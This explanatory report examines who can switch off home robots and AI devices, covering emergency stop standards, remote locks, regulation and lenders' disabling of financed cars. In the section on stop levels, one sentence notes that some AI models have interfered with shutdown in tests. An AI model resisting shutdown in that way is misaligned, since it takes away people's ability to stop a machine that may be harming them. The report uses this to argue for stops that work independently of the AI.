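# Who should hold the off switch for consumer robots and AI devices

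## What counts as switching off a robot or AI device

An off switch is any means of stopping a device or removing its main functions, such as a button, a command, a lock or the shutdown of a server the device needs. For most of the history of household machines, the switch was on the machine, and anyone standing beside it could use it. Now the maker of a car, phone or robot can often stop it over a network, and sometimes a lender, government or intruder can too. Remote disabling means deliberately using a network command to stop all or part of a device from working.

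It is hard to decide who should be able to switch off a robot in someone's home, partly because stopping it can prevent harm or cause it. A robot strong enough to lift an adult needs a stop that works at once. The same robot may bring an elderly man his meals, and he is in trouble if it stops working for a week because of a billing dispute. The phrase "off switch" also covers several distinct powers, and an argument for giving someone one of them may not justify giving them the others.

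### What is on sale in late 2026

Few households have a humanoid robot yet. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and theme parks, shops and other public venues account for most of the growth.

The best-known model for the home is Neo, from the California company 1X Technologies. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can lift 154 pounds, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (eWeek, *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*). Buyers have been able to pre-order it since October 2025, but on November 3, 2026, Koetsier (2026) still called it "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* and reported that 1X's chief executive had promised robots would reach homes before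 the end of the year.

Figure 03, from the Californian company Figure AI, is not for sale to households. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) dates the robot's first trials in real homes to late 2025. The company plans larger home pilots in 2027 and 2028, according to Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot*. Tesla's Optimus is further from being sold to households. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that its first outside customers will be companies with industrial jobs to fill.

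A buyer with less money can already order the R1 from the Chinese firm Unitree. *Year of the Robot* (Forrest and Caravello, 2026) lists the basic R1 at $4,999 in September 2026. It walks and chats but does little housework. The R1 Edu, at $15,950, can learn chores after some custom setup. The range of such robots in the United States may narrow, because the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), announced in a July fact sheet that new models of foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots can no longer get the authorisation they need for sale. Shops can keep selling models that already have it.

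AI devices without limbs, such as smart speakers, are far more common than robots, and the distinction between the two is not always clear. Koetsier describes 1X staff who use a rejected Neo head, without a body, to pick films on the television and control other devices in their homes. The head has no motors that could hurt anyone, but it does have cameras and microphones. Switching it off also ends its control of the other devices.

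### Six layers at which a robot can stop

Suppose a woman takes out a loan to buy a $20,000 humanoid robot much like Neo and installs it in her father's flat. A computer inside the robot runs the AI that controls walking and grasping. A separate AI company owns a larger language model, which runs in its data centre and turns the father's spoken requests into a plan. For chores beyond the AI's skill, an employee of the robot's maker puts on a headset and operates the robot remotely.

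The example, like real products, mixes on-board AI, which runs on the robot's own chips, with cloud AI, which runs on remote servers and reaches the robot over the internet. Oitzman (2025) reported in *1X's NEO humanoid gains autonomy with new Redwood AI model* that the model controlling Neo's movements ran entirely on the robot, while a language model elsewhere handled voice control. 1X now describes Neo's language model as "built-in". Sacra's *Figure AI* likewise describes Figure's system, Helix, as on-board. The AI's location determines what still works during an internet outage, but not who can switch the robot off, since a maker can also lock an on-board model with a software update.

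The first layer is power, which the robot gets from both its charger and its battery. If someone unplugs the charger, a battery like Neo's, at 842 watt-hours, still gives about four hours of use, and Neo can plug itself back in when the charge runs low. Turning off a main switch on the body or removing the battery stops everything on board at once, including the cameras and microphones. Neither deletes the account or any recordings on the maker's servers, and any monthly loan payments are still due.

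A switch that cuts only the motors leaves the computer running. The father can still call for help through the robot, and a helper can still look into the flat through its cameras. Emergency buttons commonly stop the motors, under safety standards that specify how a machine must come to rest. Two-legged robots balance by constantly making small motor corrections, so cutting the motors may cause 66 pounds of machine to fall on the person who pressed the button. A motor stop also doesn't protect privacy. Forrest and Caravello worry about a remote helper overhearing a confidential talk between lawyer and client, and a robot can still transmit the whole conversation with its motors off.

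Firmware is the low-level software that starts the machine and passes commands to its hardware. A firmware lock can prevent the robot from starting, or cap its speed or grip strength. The battery still charges and a hard-wired stop button still works, but the on-board AI cannot get around the lock because it can reach the motors only through the firmware. Such locks arrive through the same channel as security patches, so closing that channel would block both. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the July listing would by itself have barred security patches for foreign robots that already had approval. The FCC waived that effect the same day, and owners can receive protective updates until at least January 1, 2029.

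Cutting the network takes more than switching off the router, since a robot like Neo has 5G as well as Wi-Fi. Once every connection is down, the robot can work only if its designers included a local mode, which runs without the maker's servers. In local mode, the example robot could walk, charge itself and repeat the chores its on-board AI can manage. It would lose the cloud model, the helpers and its updates, and no one could stop it remotely. Some makers may not accept losing the remote stop, and can write firmware that requires regular check-ins with a server, so that a long enough loss of network also switches the robot off.

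The user account links the robot to a person, a means of payment and a set of permissions. Through it, the daughter can pause the robot from her phone in another city. If the maker suspends the account, the robot loses the app, the chore schedule, the helpers and the cloud model, even though nothing is wrong with the machine. It can still walk if its firmware doesn't require a valid login.

The last layer is the AI model in the cloud. If the supplier withdraws it, the robot can no longer turn a spoken request into a plan, but it keeps its on-board skills, and a human helper can stand in for the model. Helpers can matter more than any software. DroneXL (2025) reported that when the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo in October 2025, every task needed a remote operator. 1X now says that Neo works autonomously by default, but at the time of that test, ending the helper service would have ended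 the housework even though the battery, motors and firmware still worked. This is service withdrawal, in which the maker or supplier closes the servers, accounts or AI model that a device depends on, and the device loses functions without receiving any command.

### Five things a switch can do

A user can tell from the layer what has stopped working, but not how long it will stay off or what will bring it back. Five acts differ on those two points.

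The mildest form of switching off is a momentary stop. The robot halts, perhaps with a pan in its hand, and the person who halted it can start it again a few seconds later. A suspension lasts longer but ends at a set point, such as the next morning or when an update finishes. A limit on functions leaves the robot in use but disables or restricts some of what it does. It may be able to walk but not lift, be kept out of the bathroom, or have to work without remote helpers.

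Disabling until released keeps a robot off, with no time limit, until a particular party lifts the lock. Bricking makes a device permanently useless through software, whether by a command, a failed update or the withdrawal of a service.

These last two can be hard to tell apart on the day they happen. A lock that only the maker can lift is a nuisance while the maker is in business, but it bricks the device if the company fails and nobody else has the key. A limit can also come close to disabling a robot for some users. If a robot no longer responds to speech, a man who cannot use an app can barely use it, even if all its joints work.

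### Ability, authority, blocking and restoration

Whether someone is technically able to switch a robot off is a question of fact, separate from whether that person has the right to do so. The father is able to if he can reach the button, and so is a thief with the daughter's password or an engineer at the manufacturer with access to the update system.

Authority is the right to use the switch, and the person or body that has it is the switch's holder. Authority can come from ownership, legislation or a contract, and with robots the contract is often the maker's own. A customer may therefore own a robot but have agreed to let someone else stop it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) make the sale of Spot, a four-legged robot, conditional on the customer's acceptance of the company's terms. The customer agreement of another robot maker, Odd.Bot, goes further. Its "fair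 use" clause lets the company deny a customer access to both the software and the robot if it has reason to believe the customer has attempted something the clause forbids.

A third power is the ability to block a shutdown or another remote action. The daughter could refuse an update or keep the robot offline, a court could forbid a lender to use its lock, and a designer could leave remote disabling out of the product. 1X gives owners one such power over its helpers, who need the owner's approval for a session and must respect no-go zones set in the app, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. That approval controls who may operate the robot, but it would not by itself prevent the company from suspending the account.

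Restoration covers both returning a disabled device to use and the authority to do so. That authority need not belong to whoever stopped the device. There are good reasons to let anyone in the room stop a robot that is crushing somebody's hand, but weaker reasons to let anyone restart it, since that person might be a child. If a lender locks a robot, a father who urgently needs it cannot unlock it. The harm from a wrongful stop depends largely on whether the user can reverse it, since a stop the user can undo in a minute does little damage.

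### Who has a claim

The daughter is the owner. The user is the person who gives the robot its tasks, in this case the father. A bystander is anyone else the robot can reach or hear, such as a visiting nurse. Bystanders have not agreed to anything and may not know how the robot works. If a firm buys the robot for its office, the firm is the owner, its employees are users and a visiting client is a bystander.

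A contract can also make the user someone other than the owner. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) offer a choice between buying Neo and taking out "a monthly subscription to use the Robot". A subscriber who stops paying is left without a robot. Even a buyer has less freedom than owners usually do, since the terms allow only personal, domestic use and forbid resale.

The lender has money at stake until the loan is repaid. The manufacturer runs the servers, knows the product's faults and may have to answer for injuries. The AI model supplier may never deal with the household, yet its model shapes what the robot does. Ingold asks who is liable when a home robot hurts someone, and lists the hardware maker, the model developer, the firm that combined the parts and the owner who gave a vague order. Ingold finds that existing doctrine gives no clear answer. Each of these parties could cite this possible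 liability as a reason to want a switch.

The state is the seventh claimant. In the United States, its claim so far concerns which robots can enter the market. The FCC's rule is based partly on a finding that hostile actors could take control of foreign-made robots remotely, but it does not apply to robots that people already own. An intruder may be able to stop a robot but has no claim to the off switch.

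### Every off switch on one robot

The father's robot would have at least thirteen off switches.

| Off switch | Layer | Who can work it | Act | Who can restore the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button on the body | Motors | Anyone in the room | Momentary stop | Anyone in the room |
| Spoken "stop" | Motors | Anyone within earshot | Momentary stop | Anyone within earshot |
| Automatic cut-out after a fall or overheating | Motors | The robot's sensors | Momentary stop or suspension | The user, after a check |
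| Main switch or battery removal | Power | Anyone in the room | Suspension | Anyone in the room |
| Unplugging the charger | Power | Anyone in the flat | Suspension, after some hours | Anyone in the flat |
| Turning off Wi-Fi and mobile data | Network | The household; the mobile carrier for 5G | Limit | Whoever cut the connection |
| Pause or no-go zone in the app | Account | The daughter, from anywhere | Suspension or limit | The daughter |
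| End of helper sessions | Account | The maker | Limit | The maker |
| Account suspension | Account | The maker | Limit or disabling until released | The maker |
| Lock for missed loan payments | Firmware or account | The lender, through the maker | Disabling until released | The lender, through the maker |
| Firmware command or update | Firmware | The maker, or an intruder with its keys | Any of the five | The maker, unless the robot is a brick |
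| Withdrawal of the language model | Cloud model | The AI supplier | Limit | The supplier, or the maker with a new supplier |
| Government order | Any remote layer | Officials, through the maker or supplier | Depends on the order | The authority that gave it, or a court |

The first five are local stops, which work at the device itself and need no network. The spoken command counts as one only if the robot's own chips recognise the word. If the audio has to go to a data centre first, the command fails in the same outage that cuts off the daughter's app. Local stops are also the only switches a bystander can use, and each affects one robot. The maker can send a fleet-wide command, which is a firmware command to every robot of the same model at once. A single decision by the AI supplier or a government can affect just as many homes.

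## Stops that work on the spot: emergency buttons and automatic cut-outs

The father can stop his robot by pressing a button on its body. The robot can also stop itself, for instance when a motor overheats or a sensor detects an arm in the way. These local stops fail in different ways. A button helps only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button. An automatic cut-out doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but it can trigger when it shouldn't, which may leave an old man half out of his chair.

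### Three categories of stop

Engineers worked out decades ago how factory machines should stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | A factory arm | A two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ends at once | Halts as its brakes lock | Slumps or topples |
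| 1 | Stays on for a controlled halt, then ends | Slows, halts and locks | Can sit or crouch before it goes limp |
| 2 | Stays on after the halt | Holds its position | Stands still, balancing |

Category 0 is the most dependable because it works even if every program on the machine has crashed. Category 1 is gentler, and engineers can add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds even if the machine hasn't finished stopping. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, but the standards don't accept it for an emergency stop because a machine with live motors can start moving again if its controller is faulty. The standards also require a separate command to restart the machine after someone releases the emergency button.

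### Why cutting the power can hurt someone

A robot arm bolted to the floor is safe once its motors are off and its brakes are on, but a two-legged robot can still fall over. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, explain why using the "support polygon", roughly the patch of floor that the feet enclose. A machine can stand without active balancing only while its centre of mass is above that patch. A walking humanoid keeps moving its weight beyond the patch and catching itself with the next step, which it can't do without power. Brakes can lock its joints, but a robot stopped in mid-stride will still fall.

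*Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, makes the general point that a robot's fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. They warn that a robot of this kind could trap whatever is underneath if it fails badly, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. Neo weighs less than half as much, and its maker, 1X, is one of only two they name whose robots don't have a hard shell. Its fall should do less damage, though 30 kilograms is still a lot to land on a frail man.

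Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company changed the emergency stop on Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Its engineers next put a dedicated safety computer on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, so that it could come to a controlled halt before losing power or after losing contact. Even so, every Digit in the field has worked behind physical barriers.

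Prather and Keller suggest grading robots by what they do when someone hits the emergency stop or the power fails. Their scale is an example for future committees to consider, and no standards body has adopted it. At level 0 the robot simply loses power. At level 1 it brakes its joints. At level 2 it curls up to make itself smaller and cover its dangerous edges, regardless of its surroundings. At level 3 it senses its surroundings and moves to a safe position, and a sub-level adds enough reserve power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails. A level 4 robot never takes a pose from which it would hit someone if it suddenly collapsed.

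Level 4 protects people even if everything on board fails at once, but it would be hard to achieve in some of the jobs that would make a home robot most valuable. A robot helping the father out of bed has to lean over him and take some of his weight, and it is difficult to see how it could do that while always being positioned to fall away from him.

The middle levels have a different weakness because they need more software. A level 0 stop needs none, but a level 3 stop needs working cameras, a plan and a balance controller, and the fault that made the stop necessary may be in one of them. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, which is a reason to keep the stop independent of the model. *AI robots can go rogue*, an Oxford Martin School article by a robotics researcher, argues for the same separation on the simpler grounds that the AI will sometimes be wrong. It recommends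 a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter, both of which work regardless of what the AI decides.

A stop can be completely independent of software only if the robot is allowed to fall. The best compromise so far is probably Agility's, in which a small separate computer supervises the stop and the AI that plans the work plays no part in it. If that computer also runs the category 1 timer, a crash in the main program can delay the power cut by a few seconds but can't prevent it. At worst, the robot then falls, as it would have with a category 0 button.

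### The dispute over a humanoid standard

Robot makers disagree about how much of this equipment to require. Most of the American discussion takes place in the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group of more than 1,400 robotics companies. FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches*, a newsletter summary of reporting by The Information in February 2026, calls the group's quarterly talks contentious. Some members put safety above everything, while others fear that strict rules will hold the industry back. They also disagree about whether a button within everyone's reach is the safest option.

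The argument for an emergency button is that people already know what it does. A visiting nurse who has never seen the robot will understand a large red button, and she won't have time to learn anything subtler. Melonee Wise, a robotics executive who has worked on the standards, complained to Tech Briefs that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button". The argument against it is that the robot could fall on anyone close enough to press it. This objection is serious if the button cuts the power immediately, but much weaker if it makes the robot sit down first. FutureParty reports that Digit already crouches when it detects a possible problem and curls into a fetal position as it powers off.

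The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that must balance actively. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it won't apply to homes. For consumer and household robots, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. By mid-2026 ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee draft stage, at which national members comment on the text. Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group, says work began in July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

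Household humanoids such as Neo fall outside the new standard because they work in homes. According to Prather and Keller, none of the existing standards for particular kinds of robot properly fits a humanoid either, because they rest on an unwritten assumption that the machine has a fixed or stable base. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and likewise found that the key standards lag behind the technology.

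Extending the industrial standard to homes would take more than widening its scope. Safety engineers usually rate a protective function by how often it fails dangerously per hour of use. That works for a relay or a light sensor, but Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid can fall with nothing broken, because its controller couldn't handle a situation such as a loose rug. They would rather measure how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks under particular disturbances, but when they wrote, nobody had published a standard test for this. Factory operators can at least control the floors and train staff, which is harder in a home with loose rugs and perhaps a toddler.

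### What lawmakers have asked for

European law will require a stop on some home robots whether or not a humanoid standard is ready. The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. According to the machine safety firm IBF Solutions, it keeps the Directive's requirements for a normal stop control and an emergency stop. The emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which is hard for a machine that falls when it loses power. Makers can omit the emergency stop only if it would not lessen the risk because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures the danger calls for. Makers worried about falls therefore have reason to design a better stop rather than omit it.

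The Machinery Regulation may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's separate laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is clearly such an appliance. A humanoid that folds laundry could arguably be one too, while a robot that lifts people looks much more like machinery. Makers have some room to argue over the classification, which matters because the detailed rules on emergency stops are in the Machinery Regulation.

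Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement matters for a two-legged robot, which could fall on its owner when stopped.

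Article 14 covers far fewer robots than its wording might suggest. AI inside a product generally counts as high-risk only if it does a safety job, such as detecting a person in the robot's path, and if product law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A model that only plans chores would not normally qualify. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until August 2, 2028, and to leave AI in machinery mainly to machinery law. The Machinery Regulation will therefore probably matter more for a humanoid. Neither law requires the father to supervise his robot. The maker must provide the button, but the AI Act gives duties to organisations that use high-risk systems, not to people who use them privately.

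American lawmakers have done much less, and the most specific step so far came from a county. In August 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County, California, adopted a resolution on humanoid robots in commercial use. Humanoid.guide's *San Mateo County approves commercial humanoid robot rules* reports that the vote was unanimous and that the measure includes emergency kill switches, permits and fire safety. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* explains that the resolution directs county staff to draft an ordinance, so it did not create those requirements itself. Ray Mueller, the supervisor who wrote it, told KQED that he didn't intend to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it. He mainly wanted data on where the robots are and money for fighting battery fires.

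The resolution concerns commercial use, so it would not cover a robot that a family buys for itself, but it might cover some robots that work in homes. KQED mentions Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that hires out humanoids to clean homes and offices for $30 an hour, with human operators supervising remotely. If a similar firm worked in San Mateo County, its robot could need a permit and a kill switch that an identical robot would not need if the householder owned it.

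China's plans cover homes directly. On November 30, 2026, its science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. The guidelines call for ways for people to intervene and take control, so that they can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operations, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Two days later, the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. Eight cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety. The ninth, on ethics, would require a single control that turns off a robot's "emotional mode", Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*.

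This off switch would be unusual because it would limit the robot's functions without shutting it down. The robot would still move and carry the soup, but it would stop behaving like a friend. The ministry worries that people will become emotionally dependent on machines that simulate affection, and the proposal would also bar robots from encouraging such dependence. The ministry is still asking whether it should write the standard, and it allowed only December 3 to 9 for comments. If the standard goes ahead, someone will have to decide whose choice counts when, for example, a father enjoys the robot's company and his daughter thinks he enjoys it too much.

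### The American car that would stop a drunk driver

An automatic cut-out stops a machine without anyone pressing a button. Whoever chose the sensors and set the threshold decided months or years earlier when every unit of the product would stop. Americans have been arguing since 2021 about whether cars should have cut-outs of this kind.

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on November 15, 2021, ordered the Department of Transportation to require drunk-driving prevention technology in new passenger cars. According to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, the technology may monitor how someone drives and identify impairment, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively and accurately, and it must "prevent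 or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects a problem. In its earlier *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the agency took "passively" to mean that the people in the car don't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

Section 24220 describes a car that detects something about its driver and then limits itself. The definition doesn't call for a network connection or for commands from officials. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), which campaigned for the law, adds that it doesn't authorise tracking or give police or anyone else access to driving data. Opponents call the mandate a government kill switch, and *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (Dick, 2026) wrongly says that it "empowers government to remotely disable the vehicles". Lenders do stop some financed cars remotely, but they don't get that power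 from section 24220.

The critics have a better point about what the law leaves open. It doesn't require a remote switch, but its definition doesn't forbid a carmaker from connecting the sensor to a car that is already online. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before proposing a rule. The agency also read the law broadly. Its 2024 notice focused on alcohol but also covered drowsy and distracted driving, which are much harder to define. Distraction, for example, has no equivalent of the legal limit for blood alcohol.

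MADD bases its case on the number of deaths. NHTSA counted 12,429 people killed in 2023 in crashes involving at least one driver at or over the legal limit, about 30% of all US traffic deaths. MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in use. The group compares it to seat belts and airbags, which Americans now take for granted. After decades of education and policing, NHTSA conceded in its 2024 notice that progress had stalled.

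Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, made the case against it on the House floor in January 2026. He described a mother taking her children to buy groceries before a snowstorm. She swerves to avoid a pothole and a neighbour's pet, pulls over for an emergency vehicle and then hits a patch of ice, and the car classifies her as unfit to drive and strands them. He said, "the car dashboard becomes your judge, your jury, and your executioner." The example is invented, but it identifies a real gap in the definition, which specifies when the car must act but not how a sober driver gets it moving again.

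NHTSA's February 2026 report supports part of each side's case. The agency believes mature technology would dramatically improve road safety, but it found that no car in production could passively tell whether a driver was at the legal limit. Most camera systems looked for drowsiness or inattention instead. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency estimated that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. These errors would include both stopping sober drivers and missing drunk ones. NHTSA knew of no technology claimed to come close to that accuracy.

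NHTSA's estimate may be too low. A 0.1% chance of error on every trip would produce 227 million errors, and the agency doesn't explain how it arrived at a smaller number. The same report cites a government estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or very roughly one for every 1,800 trips. A system that was right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers would stop almost two sober people for every drunk one, because there are so many more sober trips.

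That might still be a good bargain. NHTSA puts the cost of a road death to society at about $14.1 million. If the technology saved 10,000 lives a year and wrongly stopped 227 million trips, it would pay for itself as long as the average wrongful stop cost less than about $620. A stop that only makes someone late for dinner costs less than that. At 99% accuracy, there would be ten times as many wrongful stops and the break-even point would fall to about $62, which a missed shift or a taxi home could cost. These sums are crude, and they leave out the rare stop that ends in disaster, as with Massie's family in the snow. But they suggest the debate should focus more on how accurate the sensors are and what a wrongful stop does to people than on whether cars should ever stop themselves.

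The timing of a stop also matters. NHTSA considers blocking a car from moving likely to be effective when the car detects alcohol before the trip begins. Stopping the car in its lane once it is on the road could cause a crash. Similarly, a robot that refuses to start lifting the father leaves him annoyed in his chair, but if it stops halfway through the lift, he is left hanging in the air.

On January 22, 2026, the House rejected Massie's amendment to remove funding for the mandate by 268 votes to 164. But in June the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Michael Cloud, Celeste Maloy and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez that denies money for writing the rule and, as MADD describes it, provides instead that the transportation secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then approved the spending bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves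 Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

After the committee vote, the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee, the full House and the Senate. A ban on spending would pause the agency's work on the rule but would not repeal section 24220. The final rule was due in November 2024. The law lets the department extend that deadline to as late as November 2027, and NHTSA's February report gave no date for even a proposed rule. Insurers may act sooner through voluntary measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has said that by 2030 its top safety award will take account of features that address risky behaviour such as impaired driving.

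### False alarms in a million homes

A home robot would face the same problem more often, because it has to check for danger all day. Suppose a million home robots each make 100 safety checks a day, perhaps whenever they pick up something heavy or come close to a person. If 0.1% of those 100 million checks raise a false alarm, the robots will make 100,000 wrongful stops a day. If real danger arises in one check in ten million, about 10 stops a day are warranted. Even if the robots catch all 10, they will make 10,000 wrongful stops for each one that protects somebody.

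These inputs are all assumptions, but the imbalance doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. When real danger is very rare, even a tiny error rate causes far more wrongful stops than warranted ones. For the two to be equally common, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in ten million.

Requiring two sensors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million, and the daily total drops from 100,000 to 100. But their mistakes are often related. Steam from a saucepan, for example, can confuse two cameras at once. Requiring agreement also means missing more dangers. If each sensor alone catches nine dangers out of ten, the pair will agree on only about eight. Designers have to choose between annoying people and failing to protect them, and a company that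 worries mainly about lawsuits might choose differently from a user who wants the device to keep working.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's latest robot, Digit 5, can move aside, stand still or sit down when its sensors detect someone nearby, depending on the situation. A mild response to weak evidence makes false alarms less disruptive, because a robot that mistakes a coat for a person and steps aside loses only a second. But Agility designed Digit 5 for industrial sites, where it can keep its distance from people. A robot that washes or lifts people has to work close to them, so it can't sit down every time someone is within reach.

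How much a wrongful stop disrupts a household depends mostly on how long it lasts. In the example, each robot stops wrongly about once every ten days. If it pauses for ten seconds and carries on when the father confirms that all is well, he will be briefly annoyed. If, with the same sensors and error rate, the stop locks the robot until a technician releases it two days later, about one robot in six will be out of service at any given moment. It therefore makes sense to let an automatic cut-out act on weak evidence if someone at home can undo it, and to require much better evidence before it triggers a lock that only the maker can lift.

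## Lenders who can disable what a buyer has not paid for

A starter-interrupt device is an immobiliser that lets a lender remotely prevent a financed car from starting after the buyer misses a payment. American lenders fit these devices mainly to cars they finance for people with poor credit records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023), the federal agency that polices consumer loans, said that "many auto lenders" require them. There doesn't seem to be a reliable recent count of the cars that have one.

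### From the loan contract to the blocked ignition

In the loan contract, the buyer agrees to a device that lets the lender disable the car. An installer wires the device, a small unit with a mobile connection, into the car's starter circuit. When the lender sends a command, the unit breaks the circuit and the car won't start. A properly installed unit can't stop a moving car, because a running engine no longer needs its starter.

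The CFPB's complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023) describes how USASF treated borrowers who missed a car payment. USASF handled the loans for U.S. Auto Sales, a chain of 31 dealerships in the American Southeast that sold cars and arranged financing. USASF considered borrowers in default as soon as they missed one payment. For the first four days, the car beeped for ten seconds every time the driver turned it on or off. On the fifth day, USASF disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay.

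The car then stays off until the lender releases it. Some lenders give the driver an emergency code or similar override that lets the car start for a limited time, often a day. The driver can use it to take someone to hospital, for example, but the car locks again when the time runs out.

### Thousands of cars disabled by mistake

USASF often broke its own rules. It admitted to the CFPB that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016 and set off more than 71,000 mistaken warnings because of programming errors, system faults and human error. In at least 5,200 of the wrongful shutdowns, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In at least 1,500 others, USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car.

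By its own count, the company also wrongly repossessed 78 cars, about one for every hundred it wrongly disabled. Part of the gap is due to timing, since USASF usually waited until a borrower was 60 days behind before sending anyone to collect the car. The complaint doesn't include how often the company used either power correctly, so the figures don't show that staff were more careless with the switch. But each repossession requires a truck and a driver, while a bug in the payment software can disable hundreds of cars before the first borrower reports a problem.

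USASF filed for bankruptcy after the CFPB sued and never answered the complaint. According to the CFPB's case page, *USASF Servicing, LLC*, a court found the company liable in August 2024 and in November ordered a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief for consumers. Those sums cover five kinds of misconduct, including charging people twice for insurance, so they don't measure the harm of disabling a car.

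The case is a weaker precedent than one would expect from the numbers. The CFPB sued over wrongful shutdowns and didn't challenge the policy of disabling a car five days after a missed payment. It relied on a general ban on unfair practices, and the court's order binds only USASF. The case page lists no step after the 2024 judgment. Borrowers with other lenders get federal protection only if the CFPB decides to bring another case, and its willingness to do so changes with its leadership.

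### Repossession without a court

Most car loans are secured, so the lender can take the car if the borrower defaults. American lenders don't usually need a judge's permission. New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a lender take the car without going to court if it "proceeds without breach of the peace" (New York State Senate, *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*).

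That condition protects borrowers more than it might seem to. Crootof (2019) explains in *The Internet of Torts* that a repossession agent must stop and involve the state if the car is in a locked building or the borrower objects. Courts in Connecticut and New York have held that a spoken objection can be enough. Repossession was also expensive, so lenders usually waited until a borrower had missed at least two payments in a row, and they often called first to negotiate.

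A lender who locks a device remotely doesn't have to send anyone to the house, so the borrower has no one to object to and the lender has little reason to call. Crootof quotes the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argued in 1998 that electronic enforcement isn't less invasive for the consumer just because it's nonviolent. Cohen imagined a repossession team that could beam an item out of a living room. Most people would still consider that an intrusion, even though the team broke no locks.

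Some states require notice before a repossession or give the borrower a chance to catch up on payments, so it matters whether a lock counts as repossession. The Uniform Commercial Code lets a lender "render equipment unusable" without taking it away, but its definition of equipment excludes consumer goods, so the phrase more clearly covers a factory press than a family car. Where a state has no specific rule, the lender's best argument is that the borrower agreed to the lock in the contract.

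A Nevada statute, published by FindLaw, classes disabling a car as "constructive repossession", so the state's repossession rules apply. A lender must wait until 30 days after the missed payment and give at least 48 hours' notice before disabling the car. The device may only prevent the car from starting, and any warning sound can last no more than 20 seconds at a time. The borrower must have the phone number of someone with authority to lift the lock. In an emergency, the borrower must also be able to start the car at least twice in each payment cycle and drive it for at least 24 hours each time.

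Nevada borrowers can't sign these rights away. If they sue and win, a court must award them at least $1,000, according to Public.Law's *NRS 598.9718*. The statute leaves a large gap, though, by exempting any lender that manufactured the car or belongs to the manufacturer's corporate group.

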